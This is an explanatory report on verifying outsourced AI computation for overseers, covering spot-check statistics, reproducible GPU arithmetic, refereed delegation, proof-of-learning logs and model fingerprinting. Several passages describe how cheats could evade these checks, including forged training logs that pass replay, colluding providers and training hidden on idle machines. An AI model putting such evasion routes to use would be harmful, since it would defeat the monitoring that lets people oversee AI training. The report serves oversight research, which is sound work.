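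### How many checks are enough

A renter can also do the spot checks. Golem, a compute network that divides each task into many subtasks, describes this in *More Twain, less cheating*. The renter computes a few of the subtasks and compares the results with those the network returned. If a fraction f of the results is false and the renter checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is:

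1 − (1 − f)^k

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The table gives the chance of catching at least one false result.

| Share of results that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad result when a fraction f of results are bad, a checker needs about 3 ÷ f checks. That number hardly depends on the total number of results, so spot-checking works well against a provider who cheats habitually across millions of small jobs. It works badly against rare offences. If one job in 10,000 involved a restricted model, 300 checks would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

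The formula also assumes that checks are never wrong. In Lin and Zhang's design, a provider caught cheating loses its unpaid earnings, so a false accusation is expensive. They assume that audits catch 90 per cent of cheating and that honest providers will put up with losing 1 per cent of their income to mistakes. Under those assumptions, an audit may wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of honest jobs. Above that limit, any audit rate high enough to deter cheats would also drive away honest providers.

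### Why honest machines disagree

Keeping false accusations that low is difficult because two honest machines can get different results from the same job. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

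A GPU splits long sums among many small processors. The order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip's design, its number of cores and the arrangement of the numbers in memory. Two providers with different GPUs can therefore follow the same instructions and finish with slightly different weights.

SETI@home allowed for rounding differences by accepting two results if their frequencies agreed within 0.1 hertz and their power readings within 1 per cent. This works when the differences stay small, but Anderson notes that in most physical simulations they grow, so two correct runs can end far apart. Training carries a similar risk, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Tolerances also rule out comparing hashes, because even slightly different results have different hashes. The parties would have to exchange whole checkpoints instead.

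One remedy is to compare only similar machines. BOINC can group computers by operating system and processor maker, or more finely by processor model, so that all machines in a class produce identical results. It then sends every copy of a job to the same class. This leaves fewer machines available to check any given job. On an open rental network, someone would also have to confirm that a provider had the GPU it listed.

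The other remedy is to fix the order of operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software library called RepOps that does this for the calculations in language models. Most of the work in a model is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the output is a long sum of products. RepOps lets a GPU work on many output numbers at once but makes it add the products for each one in a fixed order. Different types of GPU then produce the same result down to the last digit, so a checker can compare hashes of the results.

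The fixed order leaves some of the GPU's processors idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than ordinary software on the same GPU.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
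| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

The slowdown was smallest for the 1-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU and much larger on the older T4, which has less memory. Arun and colleagues report slowdowns ranging from under 30 to about 70 per cent for large matrix multiplications alone.

These tests were far from the conditions of a large training run. They ran on one GPU at a time, and they used 32-bit numbers because GPUs follow a common rounding standard more consistently at 32 bits than at 16. Large runs normally use 16-bit numbers, which are faster, so the slowdown compared with usual practice would be greater. Arun and colleagues leave computation across several GPUs to future research. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight GPUs, so the published version of RepOps could not have reproduced that run.

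### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Once honest machines agree exactly, a checker can settle a disagreement without repeating the whole job. Verde, developed mainly at Gensyn, a decentralised machine learning company, uses a method cryptographers call refereed delegation. Several providers run the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee with little computing power, such as the renter, finds out who is wrong.

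Suppose a renter hires two providers to train a model for 8,000 steps. The renter specifies the model's structure, its starting weights, the training data and all the settings. Both providers run the job and send a referee a hash of the final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result without further checks.

If they differ, the referee looks for the training step where the two runs diverged. Each provider sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, spaced 400 steps apart, and the referee finds the last hash on which they agree and the first on which they don't. Both providers then rerun only the 400 steps between those checkpoints, recording a hash every 20 steps, and the referee narrows the search again. In a third round, the referee finds the exact step. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat less than 6 per cent of the training, but storing that many checkpoints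 for an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, they repeat only about 1 per cent but need a few terabytes of storage.

Even one training step of a large model may be too much for the referee to compute. But the step is a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a known order. Each provider therefore sends a hash for every operation, covering its inputs, outputs and place in the series. These hashes must combine into the checkpoint hash the provider has already given, so the provider cannot change its account at this point. The referee looks for the first operation on which the two accounts differ.

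The referee's next step depends on what the providers disagree about. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the agreed checkpoint or to the output of an earlier operation. The referee has to compute something only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs, and then it computes just that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A large matrix multiplication can be split into smaller pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

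If at least one provider is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept that provider's answer, however many others lie. Simple voting, by contrast, needs an honest majority. If every provider is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false answer. If they all report the same false answer, there is no dispute, so the referee does not check it.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network would need many providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for instance by using the same data centre. The job also has to run at least twice. With RepOps' slowdown included, two honest runs of the 1-billion-parameter training job would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one unchecked run on A100s, and about 9.5 times as much on T4s. The same paper estimates that cryptographic proofs, the main alternative that does not need an honest second provider,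 take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job being checked.

### Waiting for someone to object

Optimistic schemes avoid running every job twice. One provider does the work and posts the result on a blockchain, along with a hash that commits the provider to all the intermediate steps. The network accepts the result unless somebody objects within a set period. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes the procedure after an objection, which is much like Verde's. The challenger repeats the job and posts its own hash. The two parties then reveal more and more detail until they reach the first step on which they differ, and the blockchain recomputes that step. The loser usually forfeits a deposit.

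TrueBit was an early design of this kind for general programs, and opML applies the idea to machine learning. When nobody cheats, the provider's only extra work is some hashing. As in Verde, one honest checker is enough. But the result stays provisional until the challenge period ends. This period often lasts several days so that congestion or censorship on the blockchain cannot shut a challenger out. Rounding differences are a problem here too, since an honest checker with a different GPU would get a different hash. The blockchain must also be able to perform the disputed step. Arun and colleagues note that Ethereum's built-in computer does not natively support decimal arithmetic, and they leave an Ethereum version of their referee to future work.

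These schemes also have to keep people checking when there is little fraud to find. A checker has to redo the whole job to verify the result, and earns a reward only if it is wrong. If the reward is 100 times the cost of a check, checking is profitable only when more than one result in 100 is false. Effective checking drives fraud below that level, so checkers who want a profit stop, and cheating becomes safe again. TrueBit's designers proposed to keep checkers interested by occasionally inserting false results and paying a large prize to whoever reported one. Users ultimately pay for these prizes.

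A publicly funded overseer could keep checking without making a profit, which would solve this problem for the jobs it could see.

### What an overseer could learn

Every method in this section needs a second party with the program, its inputs and, for a language model, the weights. If the parties disclose these, repeating the job gives an overseer good evidence that the declared job produced the declared result. The overseer can also examine the program to see whether it is a restricted model. The overseer then learns most about the model from the disclosure, and the repeated run confirms that the disclosure matches the result.

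Without that disclosure, an overseer might find little to examine even on a network that audits its providers. In Lin and Zhang's design, the public log would hold hashes, receipts and payments, but no questions or answers. The service would keep the original inputs under restricted access until the result could no longer be challenged, then delete them. Each job's signed record would include a hash of the model's weights, but the hash would identify only exact copies.

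An overseer could avoid relying on other people's honesty by repeating jobs on its own hardware. This is practical for a few answers from a language model but rarely for training. Repeating the training of Covenant-72B on the eight-GPU machine in the earlier example would take almost five years, not counting any slowdown from fixing the order of operations. This is one reason researchers have looked for ways to replay only selected parts of a training log.

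Participants who check each other's work can collude. When a project's server assigns two copies of each job at random, a group that controls a tenth of the machines will receive both copies only about 1 per cent of the time. Silaghi and colleagues found in simulations that software could detect groups of colluding machines quite effectively, as long as most machines were honest. But on a rental network like Akash, the renter chooses the provider, so a renter who wants to hide a workload can choose a provider who will keep quiet, or can skip the second run.

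Refereed delegation needs participants who are willing to contradict each other. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) extend it to deciding which of two models is more accurate. They observe that such methods often seem to work even when neither side is committed to honesty, provided the two have opposing goals. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues study cases where most machines are dishonest, assuming those machines want to be paid for results the network accepts. A renter and a provider who both want to conceal a restricted model may satisfy neither assumption, since they share a goal and may not care whether anyone else accepts their results.

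Repeating the work also doesn't show which machine did it. RepOps is designed to make different GPUs produce identical results, so a matching hash could have come from any of them. Nor does a match show what else the machine was doing, because work that nobody submits for checking is never compared. BOINC runs its jobs at the lowest priority, using whatever capacity the owner's other programs leave free, and it can confirm a result from a computer that spent most of the day on something else.

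## Proof-of-learning: a training log that others can replay

Checking part of a training run requires saved points from which to restart it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that trainers keep a log of these points and give it to a checker, who replays a few short stretches. The log would help a model's owner show who had trained it if it were stolen. It would also let a company that pays strangers to train a model confirm that they did the work.

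### What the trainer records

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using one small batch of examples. The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps. For each step, the log also lists the examples in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a step moves the weights. Keeping this log doesn't change the training itself, and most developers save checkpoints anyway.

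The trainer encrypts the log so that only the checker can read it, then signs it. The trainer publishes it with a timestamp so that anyone who copies the file later cannot claim to have published it first. The training data can stay private until somebody asks for a check, because the published hashes prevent the trainer from swapping in other examples afterwards.

The checker first examines the starting weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers drawn from one of a few standard distributions, and a statistical test can tell whether the first checkpoint looks like such a draw. The test is sensitive enough that one of Jia and colleagues' two main test models failed it after seven training steps on average and the other after a single step, when both were still doing little better than guessing. A trainer who started from an existing model must also supply a valid log for that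 model, and for any earlier model it was built from, back to one that started from random numbers.

The checker then loads a checkpoint, runs the next k steps with the logged examples and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. The interval passes if:

distance between replayed weights and logged weights ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is a tolerance that the checker fixes beforehand.

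### Why the replay needs a tolerance

Rounding differences between machines make some tolerance necessary, and Jia and colleagues measured how much. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 50,000 small pictures each. Each run made 200 passes through the data at 390 steps per pass, or 78,000 steps. They compared the resulting differences with the distance between two models that had the same structure and data but different random starts.

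Replaying single steps of the ResNet-20 run produced a largest error of about 0.1 per cent of the yardstick. Replaying the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order, produced an error of about 95 per cent, because small differences accumulated until the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Turning on the software's options for reproducible arithmetic reduced the error to 57 per cent, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. These options did not help with ResNet-50.

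The intervals therefore have to be short, and δ has to lie between the largest honest error and the yardstick. Saving one checkpoint per pass was enough in these tests. Shorter intervals allow a tighter tolerance but take more storage. The extra storage hardly matters for ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights. Covenant-72B's weights would take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its participants processed about 200 million tokens per round, which implies some 5,500 rounds, so saving one checkpoint per round would take about 800 terabytes.

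### Which intervals to replay

Replaying the whole log would take as much computation as training, so Jia and colleagues' checker measures the change between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and replays only the Q largest changes in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a trainer who skipped the work would probably have to include a conspicuous jump somewhere. In one test, they hid a single false jump in a log. Replaying the largest change in each pass would have caught it, while replaying one randomly chosen step per pass would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

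The share of the training that the checker repeats is:

Q × k ÷ steps per pass

With one interval of 10 steps per pass, this comes to 2.6 per cent of the run. With one interval of 100 steps, it is 26 per cent. Even the cheaper check reveals a lot of data, because each pass shuffles the examples and the checker sees a different selection each time. Jia and colleagues' formula for the expected share of the dataset that the checker receives is:

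1 − (1 − Q × k ÷ steps per pass)^passes

Over 200 passes, the 2.6 per cent check would reveal about 99 per cent of the examples. It would reveal far less for large language models, which usually go through most of their data only about once. But checking a few intervals per pass would then leave nearly the whole run unchecked, so a checker would have to base the number of intervals on some unit other than the pass.

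### The original security claim

Jia and colleagues wanted forging a log to take at least as much work as training the model honestly. They assumed that the checker is honest and that the forger has the finished weights, the model's structure and settings, and the training data, which the forger may alter. The forger does not know the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

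Their main argument concerns a forger who works backwards from the finished weights. Undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing one, and in their experiments the errors grew quickly when they took larger backward steps to save effort. The reconstructed starting weights also failed the statistical test. They had no proof that every such method requires a lot of computation, and presented the claim as a conjecture. They also warned that someone who knew Q could prepare for the check, and suggested using a larger Q, checking some randomly chosen intervals and occasionally testing the model's accuracy.

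### Forged logs that passed

The conjecture covered only one way of forging a log. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false logs that passed the check and took less time and storage to make than honest ones. The attack required the finished weights and a training dataset that the attacker could alter, which did not have to overlap with the original data. Forging a log on a Tesla T4, the least powerful of the four GPUs they tried, still took less time than honest training on a V100, the most powerful.

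The forged logs were shorter than the real ones. A forgery that was too short could fail the check, and one that was too long took more time to make than honest training. The table gives the range of usable lengths for each of Zhang and colleagues' two working methods.

| Training data | Steps in the honest run | Method II | Method III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
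| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten categories from ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, a 1,000-step forgery with Method II needed about 31,000 gradient calculations (the main work in a training step), compared with 78,000 for the honest run. The gap was small on CIFAR-100.

Fang, Jia and two colleagues replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* Three of the four had helped create the original scheme. They conceded that a forger could exploit the fixed tolerance, the rule for choosing intervals and public access to the training data, but they disputed the test conditions. The honest replay errors in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than their own, so they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had made and checked the logs on the same machine. The attack also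 used intervals of 100 steps, although the checker is supposed to set the length. With intervals of 10 steps, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. They concluded that publishing hashes in place of the data, along with timestamps, would deal with most of the problem.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up whose authors include all seven of the original team, reported forgeries that needed no training data and worked whatever interval the checker chose. The forger needed the finished weights and had to know the tolerance and Q. One forgery exploited the fixed tolerance and passed even when the checker replayed every interval. Another exploited the selection of the largest changes and, in tests with Q set at five, always passed unless the checker examined more intervals than the forger expected.

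Fang and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. An honest training step takes about three forward passes, so an interval of 100 steps takes about 300. The forgery aimed at the tolerance took about one forward pass per interval, or about 1/300 of the computation needed for honest training.

They also timed Zhang and colleagues' code and found that it needed much more computation than its creators had estimated. By the new count, a 1,000-step forgery with Method II would take almost twice as much computation as honest training, while Zhang and colleagues had measured it as taking less. The disagreement matters less now because the newer forgeries need far less computation than either estimate.

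### What a proof of security would need

Fang and colleagues traced the failures to gaps in the theory of how models learn. To set the tightest safe tolerance, a checker would need to know how much honest replays can differ at each point in training, and nobody knows this exactly. The researchers proved that a tightest tolerance exists for any chosen rate of accepting honest steps, but they did not show how to find it. As a partial fix, they made the tolerance proportional to the size of the change under test. This stopped all the forgeries known at the time but did not guarantee protection against new ones.

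Replaying part of a log is as good as replaying all of it only if a false step anywhere in the log would make at least one of the replayed intervals fail. Nobody knows how to choose a set of intervals that guarantees this, or whether a small one exists.

The hardest problem is a forger who carries out real training steps that end at someone else's finished weights. The resulting log would pass any replay. Honest training almost never reaches the same weights twice. Fang and colleagues found that the weights of independently trained models were further from each other than either set was from zero. But a forger who knows the final weights might be able to reach them with little computation. Fang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and all failed. They believe no such method currently exists for deep networks, but they could not rule one out, and concluded that the scheme cannot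 be formally proved secure for now.

Verde's RepOps library, which makes different GPUs produce exactly the same results, would remove the need for a tolerance when replaying the log, but training would be slower. It would not settle whether someone who already has the final weights can construct a valid log ending at them with less computation than training requires.

### Making cheating unprofitable

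*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme to pay for useful training on a blockchain. The scheme has the more modest goal of making cheating less profitable than honest training. It assumes that trainers are rational, meaning that they want to earn as much as possible.

The network assigns the task and a random seed, a number that determines every random choice in the run. The trainer divides the work into stages, saves a checkpoint after each and publishes each checkpoint's hash. The checker waits until the hashes are published, then picks some stages at random and asks for the weights before and after each one. It retrains those stages from the same seed and accepts only an exact match.

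Suppose the full job costs the trainer M and pays R, and the trainer does only a share ρ (rho) of the stages honestly. With n stages checked, and leaving out fines and competition from other trainers, the expected profit is about:

R × ρ^n − ρ × M

If R is twice M, an honest trainer earns M. A trainer who skips a tenth of the stages earns 0.9M on average if the checker examines one stage, and loses about 0.2M on average if it examines ten. Cheating therefore earns less than honest training even when only one stage is checked.

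Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image tasks, each with 1,000 stages. Checking 50 stages took each checker 6.1 per cent of the training time. Their design uses five checkers per job, so all the checking together takes about 30 per cent of the training time.

As in the optimistic schemes, checkers need a reason to keep checking when few people cheat. In the full version, the trainer runs a fifth of the stages with one of two alternative seeds, and checkers earn extra for identifying which seed the trainer used. TrueBit planted false results for the same purpose, but these stages are still valid training.

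Requiring an exact match is the weakest point in the design. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may round differently, and suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small to exploit. They ran their experiments on a single computer, so they did not test this.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) likewise assumes that using common software, or requiring only the leading digits to match, can remove the noise. Jia and colleagues' attempts with standard software options give this assumption little support, and Verde needed specially written software to get exact agreement.

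SEDULity addresses a different flaw, which is that several trainers in Zhao and colleagues' scheme may race to finish the same task, wasting the losers' work. Cao and colleagues instead have participants put down deposits, then randomly assign them to be trainers or checkers and give the trainers separate tasks where possible. Each completed stage is also a lottery ticket for the right to add the next block to the blockchain. When a ticket wins, every other participant replays that stage, while a small group of checkers samples the rest of the job. A trainer caught cheating loses the deposit. Cao and colleagues support the design with mathematical analysis and simulations.

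SEDULity would let an overseer inspect more than a rental network does, because it keeps tasks, training data and checkpoints in shared storage. But Cao and colleagues also extend the design to matrix multiplication, where the customer disguises the numbers so that the trainer learns nothing about them. An overseer who saw the same disguised numbers would learn nothing either.

The assumption that trainers are rational is a poor fit for an overseer's problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer with an outside interest in the model may gain by training it incorrectly, but leave a detailed answer to future work. Someone who wants the GPUs for a restricted model may not be deterred by the risk of losing a fee. Random checks would still catch skipped work. If a tenth of the stages are false, ten checks find at least one false stage 65 per cent of the time, and 50 checks do so more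 than 99 per cent of the time.

### A version for regulators

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed their scheme for oversight from the start. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* introduces the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a checker that particular data produced a given set of weights. A regulator could use one to check how much data and computation went into a model, or whether the data included specific harmful material.

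The trainer hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and must commit to the random seed in advance so that it can't choose a convenient one. The checker can replay intervals of the training, as in the original scheme, or use a test that needs less computation. For a short time after training on a passage, a language model predicts that passage better than similar text it hasn't seen. The checker can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the examples used just before it, without repeating the training. In experiments with small language models, the combined tests caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, though this doesn't prove that no forgery can succeed.

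Later researchers have worked mainly on making the replay exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate at higher precision than needed, round the results and record how some of them were rounded, so that an auditor could round the same way. They reproduced training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, with models of up to 117 million parameters. Verde (2025) used larger models and did not need to record the rounding. Both methods improve the check on a declared training run.

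### What an overseer could conclude from a valid log

A genuine log gives an overseer the declared model's parameter and token counts, which are needed to check a limit on training size. It also shows where training started. A model trained from random weights is not a modified copy of a restricted one, and if training started from another model, the chain of earlier logs identifies that model. The log cannot show whether the trainer used a restricted model's answers as training data. Jia and colleagues note that their scheme does not connect a model to another model trained to imitate it.

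All of this depends on the log being genuine. The scheme's designers worried about a thief who claims credit for someone else's work, but a forged log could also mislead an overseer. It could make a stolen model look as if it had been trained in-house, or falsely account for GPU time spent on something else. Under the original check, a forgery that took a three-hundredth of the computation of honest training would leave the machine free for almost all of the time the log was supposed to cover.

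Exact replay of randomly chosen stages is much harder to fool, but even a genuine log records only the training steps, not how long they took or what hardware ran them. The timestamp shows only that the log existed by a certain date. Zhao and colleagues' scheme also sets an earliest date for the training, because the seed depends on the latest blockchain block and the trainer cannot know the seed before that block appears. The seed also depends on the trainer's network identity, but this identity is only a key, so the trainer could have used any GPUs between the two dates.

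Even if other evidence showed that the declared job ran on the eight leased GPUs in the earlier example, a genuine log would not account for the other 12 days of the month. Hidden training during those days would not change any of the declared model's checkpoints, so replaying every step would not reveal it.

Finally, proof-of-learning works only if someone hands over the log. A model's owner does so to win a dispute, and a paid trainer does so to collect a fee. A renter who trains a restricted model has no such motive and can choose not to keep a log. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could serve as a "decentralized surveillance measure" for AI training, but it covers only the tasks that people submit to it. A missing log would be suspicious only if a rule required one for every hour of every machine, and an overseer could not enforce that rule without a list of machines,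 which open networks do not have.

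## Recognising which model produced an answer

A training log identifies a model by its training history, and only the trainer can supply the log. Once a model is serving users, its answers and the numbers it computes while producing them can also help identify it. Researchers mostly study this evidence to protect customers from model substitution, in which a provider sells access to one model but runs a cheaper one.

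### Paying for one model and getting another

Most people who use a large language model send requests to an endpoint, an internet address where a company answers with a named model, and pay by the token. They see the text it returns but not the model's weights. The company can cut its costs by running a smaller model than the one it named, or by quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits so that they need less memory.

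In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. All the endpoints run by Microsoft, Deepinfra and Together AI passed the test. Liang co-founded Together AI, as he discloses in the paper.

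A failed test does not prove substitution, because quantisation, a hidden watermark in the text, extra training or a wrong setting would also change the answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks. It also cites an evaluation of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, which found that some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version in how they called software tools.

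### A code made from the model's internal numbers

The most direct check needs the provider's help. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Changing the model or the prompt would change the list. A provider could save these lists as evidence, but the final layer's activations for 100,000 long queries to a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 6.7 terabytes.

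Prime Intellect's method, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), reduces the evidence about a thousandfold. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks the 128 largest activations in the final layer. It then calculates a polynomial with 128 coefficients that returns the activation at each of the 128 positions. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and decoding them requires one more two-byte number, so the evidence takes up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

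The checker needs the same weights, the prompt and the answer. Since the answer already exists, the checker can run the model over the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. It then finds the 128 largest activations at the same points in the text and compares them with the values from the polynomial. The method uses the largest activations because rounding differences between honest machines mostly affect small ones.

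Computers store a decimal number as a scale (a power of two) and a string of digits. The checker rejects a code if more than 38 of the 128 scales differ, or if the digits differ too much where the scales agree. The table shows how many scales differed in the tests.

| What the checker compared | Scales that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The same model on different GPUs or with different software | At most 28 |
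| The same model with an altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Two different models | At least 125 |

Every honest run passed and every altered run failed. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying the errors in these tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence about borderline cases. This matters little when the two models are entirely different, because the margin is wide.

Small changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight fine-tuning or minor prompt changes to be hard to spot. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantisation.

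In a comparison using a 13-billion-parameter model, making the code took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds, while a cryptographic proof took many minutes. Prime Intellect reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than producing the answer, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that reading text is usually three to five times faster than generating it. Reading is faster because processing the whole text at once keeps the GPU busier, although both tasks need about the same number of operations per token. At three to five times the speed, checking every answer would take between a fifth and a third as much GPU time as the provider uses, so a checker of a large service would have to take samples.

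### Catching cheats in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check the trial answers that contributors' machines generated for its INTELLECT-2 training run. A contributor who ran a cheaper model would have saved money and spoiled the training data. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that each machine attached a code to every answer, which slowed the machine by about 1 per cent. Trusted validators checked a random selection, usually within a minute. If a batch failed, its contributor lost a deposit and was removed from the run.

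The code shows that the text and the activations fit together, but not that the model wrote the text, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains too many improbable ones. They checked that answers had not stopped early, since longer answers take more computation to produce. A formula assigned the questions, so that contributors could not pick easy ones.

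Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that checks how each token was chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores, in an amount that depends on a setting called the temperature, and picks the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the noise is identical and the checker can repeat the choice. For each token, the checker calculates:

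difference = total for the checker's token − total for the provider's token

The difference is zero when both pick the same token, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs. Rounding can change which token wins a near tie, but the resulting difference is small. Averaged over 300 tokens, the differences separated 4-bit versions of a model from the original almost perfectly. The provider sends only the answer. The method was less sensitive with a mixture-of-experts model when the honest answers came from two types of GPU, because the honest results then varied more.

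### A committee in place of a trusted checker

INTELLECT-2 relied on a company whose validators everyone trusted. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that doesn't need such a company. A scheduler splits the model into consecutive slices, each held by a group of machines. For every job, a public random draw picks one machine in each group to do the work and several others to check it. The worker publishes hashes of its activations, and the checkers recompute the slice and vote on whether the results match.

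To stop checkers from voting "yes" without doing the work, VeriLLM makes each one publish a hash of its own activations, then reveal a few activation values at randomly chosen positions. A checker that did not run the model has almost no chance of getting these values right, and it loses its deposit if they are wrong. Requests for work and requests for checking look the same, so a machine cannot put effort into only one kind. A worker that loses a vote can appeal once to a larger committee.

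Wang and colleagues tested the design on ten machines with a 7-billion-parameter model. It caught more than 99.9 per cent of attempts to use an 8-bit version and settled each case within about three seconds. They put the overhead of checking at about 1 per cent of inference, but their timing breakdown implies 2.6 per cent (33 milliseconds of checking for 1,278 milliseconds of inference).

TOPLOC requires trust in the checker, whereas VeriLLM requires an honest majority among all the network's checkers. On a network where one person can register many keys, deposits must be large enough to make buying a majority expensive. VeriLLM also requires each machine to register a description and a hash of the model it hosts. This would give an overseer a useful record, although the provider supplies the information.

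### Asking questions from outside

A customer can test an endpoint without the provider's help by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Single answers are little use for this, because a model normally gives a different answer each time. Gao and colleagues compare two whole collections of answers. They put the same 20 to 25 prompts to both models, collecting ten answers per prompt on average. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. For answers to the same prompt, they calculate:

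distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two collections

If both collections come from the same model, answers are as similar across the collections as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Comparing the trusted model with itself many times shows how large the distance can get by chance. An endpoint fails if its distance is larger than chance would explain.

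With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77 per cent of the time. It almost always detected when one model had been swapped for another, except between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three-quarters of swaps. Each test of a commercial endpoint cost at most a dollar. The commercial audit accepted any endpoint that matched either of two versions of Meta's weights, so some altered endpoints may have passed.

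Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026) reduced the test to one-word answers. Language models don't choose randomly when asked to, and each model has its own biases. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner set ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in each of four languages, and put the resulting 40 questions to 165 models up to 30 times each through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

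For each question, Bruckner measured how far apart two models' answers were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

Here P and Q are the shares of each answer from the two models, and H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the two models have identical shares, and 1 if one always answers 42 and the other always answers 47. Averaged over all 40 questions, the divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between answers from different models.

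An identity test accepts a claim if the distance is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the test reject more true claims but accept fewer false ones. The table gives the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common.

| Questions used | Requests, at 15 per question | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
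| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These figures come from comparing a model with itself under the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the chance that a true claim scored better than a false one fell from 97 to 88 per cent. Bruckner left out models whose hidden reasoning users cannot switch off, such as OpenAI's o-series, and did not test whether the fingerprints stay stable over several months.

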